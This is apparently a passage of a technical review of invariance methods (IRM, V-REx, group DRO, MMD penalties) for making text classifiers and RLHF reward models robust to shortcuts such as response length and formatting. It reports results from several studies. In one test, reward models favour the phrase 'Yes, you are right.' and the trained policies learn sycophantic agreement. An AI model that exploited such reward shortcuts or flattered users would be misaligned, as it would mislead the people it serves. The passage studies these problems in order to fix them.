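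Each experiment was more realistic than the last. The first used strings of letters, where the premise entailed the hypothesis if both started with the same letter. An extra letter matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and a quarter of the training labels were wrong. For the second, Dranker and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 549,000 real sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. They put an artificial token in front of each hypothesis, and this token indicated the right label 70% or 90% of the time.

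Natural shortcuts are harder to control. To measure them, the researchers trained a separate model on the shortcut alone, such as a BERT model given only the hypothesis. They counted a pair as agreeing with the shortcut if this model was confidently right about it, and as conflicting if it was confidently wrong. They then sampled environments in which 70% and 90% of these pairs agreed with the shortcut.

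| Data and shortcut | Shortcut helps: ERM | Shortcut helps: IRM | Shortcut misleads: ERM | Shortcut misleads: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, extra letter | 85.3% | 75.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SNLI, artificial token | 93.5% | 92.3% | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| SNLI, wording of hypothesis | 97.4% | 91.4% | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| MultiNLI, word overlap | 96.7% | 95.4% | 62.7% | 64.1% |

(The last row gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. In the first two rows, the shortcut helps on 85% and 80% of examples in the "helps" columns. In the other two it helps on all of them.)

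IRM's gain over ERM shrinks from 100 points on the letter strings to 4.3 with the artificial token, 2.5 with the wording of the hypothesis, and about 1.5 with word overlap. The standard deviation between IRM runs was 2.3 points with the wording of the hypothesis, slightly less than the gain, and 3.9 points with word overlap, well above it. The gain shrinks partly because ERM relied less on the shortcut in the realistic tests. In the letter strings, the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the true rule 75%. The artificial token is right 80% of the time, but a BERT trained without tokens reaches about 89%, so ERM had less to gain from the token. IRM also did not fully remove the reliance that remained. With misleading tokens, it recovered 4.3 of the 9.8 points that ERM lost compared with the model trained without tokens.

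Some of the remaining errors on the natural shortcut in SNLI may be unavoidable. Two of five annotators disagreed with the majority label on 31% of the conflicting pairs, compared with 11% of the agreeing pairs.

The advantage also disappeared when fewer examples contained the shortcut, when the shortcut was weaker, or when there was less training data. When the shortcut was word overlap, IRM beat ERM only at the largest training size in that comparison. Some runs made near-random predictions even on the training data. IRM did no better than ERM on one separate test set built to expose shortcuts in natural language inference, and did worse on another.

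All the environments in this study were designed to differ in the strength of a known shortcut, so these small gains came under conditions chosen to suit IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues later incorrectly described the study as a test of MultiNLI's natural genres, such as fiction and travel guides.

### Invariant language modelling

Researchers can also apply IRM to a language model before adapting it to a task. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) continued training DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT) and RoBERTa with a variant of IRM that has no penalty to tune. Each environment has its own output layer, or head, and the model averages the predictions of all the heads. Training takes a batch from each environment in turn and updates only that environment's head and the shared body. In theory, once no head can improve its own environment's loss, the shared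 body solves the IRM problem.

In one test, half the training articles were clean Wikipedia text and half were full web pages, including the HTML code. On clean text, DistilBERT's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts words) was 4.43 with the invariant method and 4.71 with ordinary training (ERM).

Another test targeted gender stereotypes. One environment contained ordinary text, and the other contained text with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. ERM lost its gender preference only when the two environments were about equal in size, while the invariant method matched that result with a tenth as much swapped text as ordinary text. But the invariant method alternates between environments, so it draws as many batches from the small one as from the large one, and part of this gain may again come from resampling. A closer comparison would have shown ERM the swapped text as often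 as the ordinary text.

The most natural test used the Pile, a large collection of text from 20 sources, with 11 for training and nine for testing.

| Method (DistilBERT) | Perplexity, training sources | Perplexity, new sources | Average on GLUE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26.0 | 31.5 | 72.1 |
| Averaged heads, all updated together | 22.3 | 32.8 | 72.3 |
| Averaged heads, taking turns | 20.3 | 30.3 | 72.5 |

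Taking turns lowered perplexity by 4% on the new sources and by 22% on the training sources. A method that stops using unstable cues should lose some accuracy on its training sources, so most of that 22% probably comes from the extra heads and not from invariance. Comparing the last two rows still suggests that taking turns helps with new text. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the methods hardly differed. Peyrard and colleagues conclude that these sources are not the best environments for such tasks, and they leave open how to choose better ones. They also caution that much larger models may behave differently.

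### Nine shortcuts and a frozen encoder

The most favourable results for IRM on text date from November 2026. Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT, so that training never changed the 768 numbers it computes for each text, and trained only a linear layer on top. ERM and IRM therefore adjusted exactly the same weights. They tested three ways in which a shortcut can arise:

- **The label produces the cue.** They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". It matched the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other. They also flipped 20% of the training labels.
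- **A hidden factor influences both.** An unseen variable changed some of the labels and also determined the inserted word, which misreported the variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection links them.** They inserted nothing, but kept texts so that an existing property matched the label 70% or 90% of the time. The property was the star rating for book reviews and the length of the text for news articles and film descriptions.

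At test time, they reversed the cue completely. The tasks were to tell helpful Amazon book reviews from unhelpful ones, sort AG News articles into four topics, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions.

| Origin of shortcut | Dataset | As in training: ERM | As in training: IRM | Reversed: ERM | Reversed: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Book reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
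| Label | News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label | Films | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Hidden factor | Book reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Hidden factor | News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Hidden factor | Films | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection | News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection | Films | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

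IRM beat ordinary training in all nine reversed tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data. The news and film results under selection, where IRM gained 8 and 49 points respectively, are the most relevant to reward models because the shortcut there is length.

IRM helped even when the two environments differed only slightly in the strength of the shortcut, and it helped more as the difference grew. It worked both when the text determines the label (a news article's topic) and when the label shapes the text (a film's genre), as long as each environment had the same mix of labels. Preference comparisons can always meet this condition because the order of the two responses is arbitrary.

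The hidden-factor results are less certain than the others. In a separate search over penalty strengths, ERM beat every version of IRM on the shifted data in all 12 hidden-factor comparisons, although the accompanying text describes IRM as consistently better.

Another problem is that the search selected the penalty strength of 100 based on accuracy on shifted data. IRM was less accurate than ERM on ordinary validation data in all nine settings, so a developer who tuned by validation accuracy would have chosen the weakest penalty. Results changed little for penalty strengths between 50 and 125, but the best order of magnitude differed from task to task.

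### Gender and actors' names

Two further tests used cues that already mean something to a pretrained model. Bias in Bios contains about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Grunenwald and colleagues paired mostly male professions with mostly female ones. They sampled two training environments in which 99% and 80% of people had the typical gender for their profession, and flipped a quarter of the labels. In the test set, everyone had the less typical gender. Across ten pairs, accuracy averaged 43.35% with ERM and 78.78% with IRM at a penalty strength of 1,000.

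ERM relied on gender most when the two professions were similar. IRM raised accuracy from 28.3% to 72.3% on the five most similar pairs and from 58.4% to 85.3% on the five least similar. IRM did not always remove the reliance on gender. Accuracy in telling attorneys from paralegals rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

In the other test, the researchers added an actor's name to 5% of the training film reviews. They paired Morgan Freeman's name with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. Overall test accuracy is an average over unchanged reviews, reviews with a helpful name and reviews with a misleading name.

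| Method | Overall accuracy | Average loss from a misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.739 | 0.186 |
| IRM, penalty 10 | 0.745 | 0.146 |
| IRM, penalty 100 | 0.704 | 0.049 |

The small gain at a penalty of 10 is within the variation between runs. At a penalty of 100, IRM relied much less on the name but was also less accurate than ERM on unchanged reviews (71.6% vs. 75.9%).

The low average accuracy loss at that strength is also misleading, because two opposite effects partly cancelled. Adding Freeman's name to negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while adding Sandler's name to positive reviews raised it by 5.1 points, because the penalty had made the model respond to Sandler's name in the wrong direction. A single penalty could have the same uneven effect on a reward model with several shortcuts, which would be hard to see in an average.

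### From a frozen encoder to a fine-tuned language model

Freezing the encoder makes the comparison clean, but it also avoids IRM's main weakness in large networks. A linear layer with 768 inputs can't memorise tens of thousands of texts, particularly when many of their labels are wrong, so the penalty keeps working. A fully fine-tuned model may satisfy the penalty by memorising exceptions or changing the features, while still relying on the shortcut.

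The gap between the two inserted-word experiments fits this explanation. IRM gained 4.3 points with a fully fine-tuned BERT and 38 to 58 points with a frozen DistilBERT. But the frozen experiments also had wrong labels, which make stable features less useful and the model more likely to rely on a shortcut. The search over penalty strengths also varied the amount of label noise. The table gives accuracy at a penalty of 100 with the inserted word reversed.

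| Dataset | No wrong labels: ERM | No wrong labels: IRM | 25% wrong: ERM | 25% wrong: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 41.2% | 67.6% | 6.1% | 67.2% |
| News | 80.7% | 73.3% | 30.9% | 80.5% |
| Films | 51.6% | 68.5% | 7.5% | 73.8% |

Without wrong labels, IRM's gain was much smaller, and on news it did worse than ERM. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. In both, IRM helped most when the shortcut predicted the training labels at least about as well as the stable features did. That is somewhat encouraging for reward models, since annotators often disagree and quality is hard to measure.

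Testing on a complete reversal also exaggerates the gain a developer could expect. If the star rating matched the label in 80% of the validation data for the book reviews with selection, which is the average of the two environments, the reported accuracies imply that ERM is right on 92% of reviews where the rating matches the label and 54% of the others, while IRM is right on 80% and 72%. If the rating stopped predicting the label and matched it only half the time, ERM would be right on 73% of reviews and IRM on 76%, a gain of 3 points instead of the 18 under complete reversal. IRM would do worse than ERM whenever the rating matched the label more than about 61% of the time.

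Finally, Grunenwald and colleagues knew the shortcut and built two environments that differed almost only in that shortcut. Having two environments for one shortcut met the linear theory's requirement of more environments than spurious features. Naturally collected text would rarely meet it. Anyone who can build such environments can usually also tell which examples conflict with the shortcut, and could balance the data or use group DRO instead. The researchers compared IRM only with ERM, so their results don't show whether IRM would beat these simpler methods.

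Few studies have tested these objectives on fully fine-tuned large language models, and Grunenwald and colleagues still listed such tests as future work in late 2026. Some recent work applies the idea to other problems. For example, *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) uses an IRM-style objective to edit a model that handles both images and text.

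*Against All Likelihood* (2026) suggests looking for invariance in the model's answers instead of during training. It argues that IRM struggled partly because a label carries only a few bits of information and reveals little about how a classifier reached it. A comparison between two responses carries at most one bit. The paper proposes asking a language model the same question in several contexts, such as different personas or languages, and then asking it what the answers have in common. Developers could also fine-tune the model on the result. The proposal is still a sketch, and one weakness is that a mistake the model makes in every context will also look invariant.

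## Does preference data meet the conditions these methods need?

Preference data mostly does not meet these conditions. Developers can split it into environments in several ways, but annotators tend to favour long, well-formatted responses in most of them, so the methods have little variation to detect. The data probably also contains more shortcuts than environments. Annotators are less consistent in some domains than in others, which makes even the true reward look unstable. Some differences between groups also reflect what people actually want.

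### Possible environments

A developer could group comparisons by prompt domain, annotator, date, source dataset, or the models that wrote the responses.

Shortcuts vary by domain. *UNMASK* (2026) introduces a tool for finding shortcuts in text data and applies it separately to parts of the RewardBench 2 test set. In one part, length and formatting were the main cues, mostly associated with the rejected response. In another, length had an odds ratio of 2, although the designers meant that part to be neutral. In a third, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate cues was significant.

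But domains often differ in more than their prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) contains about 40,000 comparisons on general, science, coding and multilingual prompts. One company supplied the annotators for the multilingual prompts and another supplied those for the rest, so differences between the multilingual data and the other domains may come from the annotators.

The date of collection is another option. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, collected in two waves in spring and autumn 2025. If the waves drew on different people, a difference between the waves could come from the annotators rather than the date.

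MultiPref, which Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Feedback Forensics*, isolates the effect of the annotators better, because experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs. Grouping pairs by the models that wrote the responses gives the most environments. Each prompt in HelpSteer3-Preference has responses from two of 17 models, which allows up to 136 pairings.

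The contrasts are sharpest between whole datasets. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into interpretable features, on the differences between paired responses. To compare datasets, they had a language model judge which response in each pair showed a feature more, then estimated how the feature changed that response's chance of winning, holding length equal.

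| Cue | Favoured in | Disfavoured in |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, on-topic answers | All datasets | – |
| Structured formatting | All datasets | – |
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusal of harmful requests | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena |

An invariance method could detect the last four cues because their effects change sign between datasets. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, users and response models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, found that factual claims dominate HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment has relatively more moral and personal content. A cue's effect may therefore change between these datasets because different questions call for different kinds of answers.

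### Cues that every group favours

Length is the shortcut developers worry about most, and it is hard to detect by comparing groups. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) used three datasets, one labelled by human annotators, one by upvotes on a technical forum and one by an automatic rule. It found that reward scores correlated strongly with length.

In MultiPref, the preference for verbose responses had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Findeis and colleagues define strength as agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs to which the trait applies. If verbosity applied to every pair, a strength of 0.31 would mean that annotators chose the more verbose response 65.5% of the time, and 0.37 would mean 68.5%.

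With these two rates in the IRMv1 penalty formula, a rule that uses only verbosity would have a confidence of 0.67 and a squared slope of 0.00011 in each pool. The squared slope for the colour rule in Colored MNIST was 0.0075, about 67 times as large. The penalty would have to be that much stronger to have the same effect on the verbosity rule, and it would then also react to random differences between samples.

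Smaller pools would not solve this. The median annotator in Community Alignment judged 67 pairs, so an estimate of how often that person picks the longer response has a standard error of nearly 6 points. That is twice the gap between experts and non-experts. Reducing the error to one point would take about 2,200 comparisons from the same person.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) use differences between annotators as the source of variation and prove when those differences are sufficient to recover the factors that all annotators share. They model each person's reward as a linear function of some hidden factors. If one annotator considers factors 1 to 4 and another considers 3 to 5, the method keeps 3 and 4. For it to keep only the legitimate factors, and all of them, the annotators' weights must vary enough, every annotator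 must use every legitimate factor, and no spurious factor can be common to all annotators. The MultiPref results suggest that length is a spurious factor common to all of them. It is also doubtful that every annotator uses every legitimate factor, and a single annotator who never checks facts would cause the method to discard accuracy.

### Counting cues against environments

Linear IRM needs more environments than spurious features. But Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have fewer environments than stable features, and far more spurious features than stable ones.

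Preference data seems to fit that expectation. Movva and colleagues found 47 features that significantly predicted choices across five datasets. Many are legitimate, and some may be versions of the same feature in different datasets, but if each dataset were one environment, even five spurious features would be too many. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined only 50 response pairs scored by one reward model and identified six likely shortcuts, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. With six spurious features and five environments, two independent combinations of those features could still satisfy IRM's constraint.

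Splitting the data more finely helps less than the number of groups suggests. Crossing four prompt domains with five countries gives 20 groups, but if domain and country each shift the average cues by a fixed amount, those groups provide at most $4+5-1=8$ independent constraints.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) argue in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that IRM and DRO need annotations of the spurious attributes, which are hard to obtain for preference data. This is true of group DRO when the groups are defined by label and cue. IRM needs only environment labels. Most datasets can supply these in some form, so the problem for IRM is the quality of the environments.

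### When annotators are noisier in one domain

The methods also assume that the stable features predict the label equally well in every domain. Suppose each pair has one better response, and annotators pick it 75% of the time in one domain and 65% in another, where the questions are harder to judge. Suppose also that the model already identifies the better response correctly, so training only has to determine how many points higher to score it.

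| | Careful domain | Noisy domain |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators pick the better response | 75% | 65% |
| Best lead in points | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.562 | 0.647 |
| Loss at the best shared lead (0.85) | 0.568 | 0.653 |

V-REx penalises the true reward because its loss differs between the two domains. The difference is 0.1 times the lead, so the penalty shrinks the lead, from 0.85 without a penalty to 0.27 at $\beta=100$. This shrinkage alone would not change which response scores higher. But suppose the longer response wins 68% of the time in both domains. A rule that uses only length then has a loss of 0.627 in each domain, while the true reward has a mean loss of 0.611. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 11, the V-REx objective is lower for the length rule than for the true reward. That is a weaker penalty than the one needed to remove reliance on colour in Colored MNIST.

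IRMv1 fails in the same way. At the shared lead, the model is underconfident in the careful domain and overconfident in the noisy one, with a squared slope of 0.0018 in each. That is about 16 times the penalty on verbosity in MultiPref. IRMv1 favours the length rule once $\lambda$ exceeds about 9.5. The 10-point difference in noise is hypothetical, but even a 3-point difference around the same average would penalise the true reward more than verbosity.

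Group DRO keeps the true reward, but it shifts more and more weight to the noisy domain, whose loss is higher at any positive lead. It ends at a lead of 0.62, which minimizes the noisy domain's loss. The loss there is 0.647 on the noisy domain and 0.586 on the other. With those losses, equal starting weights and a step size $\eta_q$ of 0.1, the noisy domain would have 96% of the weight after 500 updates of each group. A reward model with many features to learn would then learn them mostly from the least reliable labels.

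Real annotators seem to differ in this way, though probably by less. In HelpSteer3-Preference, weighted agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.857 on multilingual prompts and about 0.895 in the other domains. The multilingual annotators also said "slightly better" more often. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the two companies trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, but judgements on them resembled those in the general and science domains, which makes the first explanation more likely.

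One remedy is to give each domain its own scale $s_e$, so that the predicted probability is $\sigma(s_e\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the score difference. The true reward can then reach the lowest possible loss in both domains. But the IRMv1 penalty only measures whether rescaling the scores would reduce the loss, so once each domain has its best scale, the penalty is zero for every model, including one that relies on length. The check has to compare the relative weights of features across domains instead, because careless annotators shrink the weights on accuracy and length by about the same factor, while a shortcut that weakens in one domain loses weight relative to accuracy.

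Another option is to subtract a baseline loss from each domain's loss before comparing them. The obvious baseline, the loss of the best model for that domain, can have the opposite of the intended effect. In Colored MNIST, the lowest possible losses using both cues are 0.277 and 0.415. The shape rule exceeds them by 0.286 and 0.147, while the ERM rule, which relies on colour, exceeds them by only 0.009 and 0.008. V-REx would then favour the ERM rule because its excess losses are smaller and nearly equal.

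*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses a better baseline, the lowest loss that the same representation could reach in that environment. In the noise example, the true reward's loss exceeds this baseline by only 0.006 in each domain. Adding a separate scale for each domain would reduce the excess to zero, while a mixture of accuracy and an unstable length cue would still exceed its baseline. However, a model that used length alone would also pass, because a single feature has no relative weights to compare.

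Repeated labels can provide a baseline without a model. If two annotators judge a pair independently and each picks the better response with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This is 62.5% in the careful domain and 54.5% in the noisy one, so we can calculate $p$ from the agreement rate. HelpSteer3-Preference collects three to five judgements per pair, but it keeps only the three that agree most and drops pairs with large disagreements, so its published labels would make annotators look too reliable. A shared preference for longer responses would also make them look too reliable.

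### Disagreement that is not bias

Some differences between groups are matters of taste rather than errors. Most annotators in the Community Alignment dataset prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. This was by far the most divisive feature they found in the dataset.

Suppose two responses differ only in that one is formatted as a list, and annotators choose the list 75% of the time in one group and 45% of the time in another of equal size. ERM learns a single score that favours lists, which predicts 60% of choices correctly. No weight on format is best for both groups, so IRM removes format from the representation. In this case, enforcing invariance discards a preference and makes the model worse than ERM, because it can then only guess. A model that is given the annotator's group predicts 65% correctly. Movva and colleagues improved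 their predictions for each annotator by about one point of AUC by personalising only this feature, using 16 conversations from that annotator.

Refusals show why statistics alone can't separate bias from preference. Annotators favour refusals of harmful requests in HH-RLHF and disfavour them in Chatbot Arena. A reward model trained on both datasets with an invariance method would tend to ignore whether a response refuses, although most developers would want to keep the HH-RLHF preference and discard the Chatbot Arena one.

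*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that disagreement among annotators is worth preserving. It adds that a choice between two responses hides much of that disagreement, even when the dataset records who made each choice, and recommends also collecting ratings and other kinds of feedback.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) describe preferences as a mixture of reward functions that vary between people and over time. They propose a model that infers a new person's reward function from a few of that person's choices. They prove that their basic version can remain wrong no matter how many choices it is given, and that adding response times solves the problem. They attribute this error to the binary labels, but the proof covers only a one-layer model that decodes choices linearly. An ordinary logistic regression could recover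 the new person's weights from enough comparisons, so the limit comes mainly from that architecture.

### When the person who asks is also the judge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a preference dataset as an observational study in which the pair of responses is the treatment and the annotator's choice is the outcome. The data must meet two main conditions before it can be used to learn how people would choose between responses they have not seen. First, no hidden trait can influence both which comparisons people see and how they choose. Second, every relevant combination of features must occur in the data, a condition called latent overlap.

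Datasets in which users write their own prompts easily violate the first condition, because a person's goals affect both the question and the judgement. HH-RLHF also violates the second, because annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and a different set for harmlessness. The objective and the type of prompt therefore always changed together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used synthetic labels for the missing combinations to test whether reward models could apply each objective to the other type of prompt. All three of their models, including one trained with an adversarial invariance penalty, scored just below 55%. Using the two sets as environments would not have supplied the missing combinations.

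Weaker overlap is also harmful, even when every feature is legitimate. Another experiment used responses from the UltraFeedback dataset and defined the better response by a score that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. The correlation between the two qualities was varied in training, and the reward models were then tested on pairs where it was negative.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
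|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, close to the value in the third row. Accuracy in that row is 8 points lower on the shifted test, but it drops by about 5 points even with no correlation in training, so the correlation accounts for about 3. Neither quality is spurious here, so a method that removed one of them would only lose information.

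Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that weaker conditions might be enough if the data come from several environments. They leave that case to future work.

### Inferring environments from the data

If no useful environment labels exist, an algorithm can try to create them. The method in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* has three steps:

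1. Train a reference model with ERM.
2. Freeze it and divide the training examples into two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model with IRM or group DRO on these environments.

If the reference model relies entirely on a shortcut, the ideal split puts examples that agree with the shortcut in one environment and the exceptions in the other. On Colored MNIST, the method reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%. The method failed on versions of Colored MNIST with less than 10% label noise, because ERM then learned shape, which the method treated as the shortcut.

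A reward model is likely to mix good and bad cues, but even a reference model that uses only length can make a good cue look unstable. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the longer response wins 60 times. The split puts those 60 pairs in one environment and the other 40 in a second. The more accurate response wins 42 of the 60 (70%) but only 22 of the 40 (55%), so accuracy looks unstable too. This doesn't happen in Colored MNIST because colour depends only on the label, which leaves shape equally reliable in both environments.

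Lin, Tan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the problem in general from inputs and labels alone. Suppose one cue agrees with the label 75% of the time in the pooled data, and a second cue agrees 85% of the time. The 75% cue may be stable across environments while the other varies between 80% and 90%, as in Colored MNIST. Alternatively, the 85% cue may be stable while the other varies between 70% and 80%. Both processes can produce the same pooled data, so any algorithm that picks the right cue in one case picks the wrong one in the other. The researchers built a dataset of the second kind, with colour as the stable cue. Environment inference reached 17.8% accuracy on it, compared with 80.1% for ERM and 84.7% for IRM with the true environments.

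Their own method infers environments from additional information, such as the time or place of collection. This information must not help predict the label once the stable features are known. For every spurious feature, there must also be a way to split the data using this information that changes how the feature relates to the label. In a test on face photographs where gender was the shortcut for predicting smiling, using one additional attribute did not improve on ERM's worst-group accuracy of 47.6%. Using seven attributes raised it to 67.3%, and IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%.

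By these conditions, annotator identity is a poor basis for environments in preference data, because annotators' tastes and carefulness directly affect the label. It is better to group the data by which models wrote the responses, provided that annotators don't know which model wrote what. The stronger model is wordier in some pairings and terser in others, so the link between length and quality changes. This could expose length as a stand-in for quality. But if annotators like long responses, length causes their choices in every pairing, and it would be a stable feature to keep under Lin, Tan and colleagues' definition.

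## Do invariance penalties make reward models more robust?

Invariance penalties can make reward models more robust to a cue that developers specify in advance, most clearly when researchers have inserted that cue into the training data. On ordinary benchmarks, accuracy gains over standard reward models range from about half a point to three points. These results come from distribution matching and related penalties. None of the four main studies tests IRM, V-REx or group DRO, so they do not show whether those objectives would beat well-tuned ordinary training (ERM) on a language reward model.

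Wang and colleagues penalise differences in the distribution of scores between groups of responses, such as short and long ones. Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM (unrelated to the preference dataset of that name), penalises correlations between scores and several suspected shortcuts. Ng and colleagues' method, CARD, first learns a representation that is independent of a named cue, then trains a reward model on it. CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), splits the representation into two parts without naming any cue.

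| Method | Extra information needed | Repeated runs | Effect on a trained policy | Cue in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty | Value of the cue for every response | Three policy runs in one of four tests | Less bias, but sometimes lower accuracy | The penalised cue |
| PRISM | Scores for every suspected cue | No error bars | Higher win rates | Penalised cues and general benchmarks |
| CARD | Value of the cue for every text | Eight | No policy trained | The penalised cue |
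| CausalRM | None | Three | Better maths answers and dialogue | Cues not named in training |

### Matching scores across values of a cue

Wang and colleagues sort the responses into $M$ bins by the value of the cue, for example by length. They then add a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty for every pair of bins to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

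where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. With 10 bins there are 45 pairs to compare, and with 30 bins there are 435.

The penalty follows from a causal diagram in which length is statistically independent of the part of a text it does not influence. If a reward model is counterfactually invariant to length, its score depends only on that part, so the scores must have the same distribution in every length bin.

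A reward model can have a penalty of zero even if its scores depend on length, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose half the prompts are casual questions and half are coding problems. A reward model scores long answers to casual questions 1 and short ones −1, and does the opposite for code. Half the scores in each length bin are 1 and half are −1, so the penalty is zero. But switching any response between long and short changes its score by two points.

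The diagram also leaves out common causes of length and quality. If a stronger language model writes answers that are both longer and more accurate, 70% of long responses might be accurate but only 30% of short ones. A reward model that scores accurate responses 1 and inaccurate ones −1 then has an average score of 0.4 on long responses and −0.4 on short ones, even though length doesn't affect its scores. The penalty treats this difference as bias. With a linear kernel, which compares only averages, the model can remove the difference by subtracting 0.4 points from every long response and adding 0.4 to every short one, which biases it against length.

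A second version of the penalty avoids this problem in some datasets by comparing the bins separately among preferred responses and among rejected ones. Wang and colleagues call this version conditional and the first one unconditional. They also give a version for DPO's implicit reward, but all their experiments use explicit reward models.

### Tests on agreement, length, concepts and demographics

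The first test concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests the correct answer to a question but sounds unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. Averaged over three runs, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 93% of prompts with the standard reward model, 63% with the unconditional penalty and 20% with the conditional one.

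The conditional version did better because of how the dataset was designed. Four in five responses with the phrase are correct, compared with one in five without it, so even a perfect reward model gives responses with the phrase higher scores on average. The unconditional penalty penalizes it for this difference. Preferred responses are all correct and rejected ones all incorrect, so a perfect model scores the responses within each group equally, with or without the phrase, and its conditional penalty is zero.

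The measure exaggerates the improvement. A policy that used the phrase in 97% of its responses to every prompt would use it in all 50 responses to a prompt only about a fifth of the time. A result of 20% could therefore mean that the phrase appeared in anywhere from a fifth of the responses to nearly all of them. Since the user's suggestion was always correct, the test also doesn't measure whether the policy would agree with a wrong answer.

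The length test has the fairest baseline. Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with the conditional MMD penalty, varying the number of bins, the penalty strength and the KL penalty. They compared these with 56 policies trained on a standard reward model, for which they varied the KL penalty, the learning rate and an explicit deduction for length. At a given response length, the policies trained with the MMD penalty generally had higher win rates, so the penalty did more than shorten the answers.

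When Wang and colleagues ranked 50 responses to each prompt by score, stronger penalties moved shorter responses towards the top. They interpret this as a reduction in length bias, but it could also be partly an overcorrection like the one in the example above. A ranking alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

The third test turned sentiment classification into a preference task, with the correct label as the preferred response and the wrong label as the rejected one. In the training data, all positive reviews mentioned one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. The bias score measures how far mentioning the concept shifts the policy's predictions towards positive or negative, and zero is best. The table averages three concepts per dataset, ignoring the direction of the bias. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept.

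| Dataset | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional | Bias: standard | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Bias fell in every dataset, but the accuracy figures make the cause uncertain. On IMDB, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy by 16 points and left the policy close to guessing. A policy that guesses has little bias towards any concept, so the low bias score there is not evidence of robustness. On Yelp, accuracy rose by 28 points, and it also rose on reviews that did not mention the concept. The 13-point fall in bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Policy training may have gone wrong with the standard reward model for other reasons, and the penalty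 may have made training more stable.

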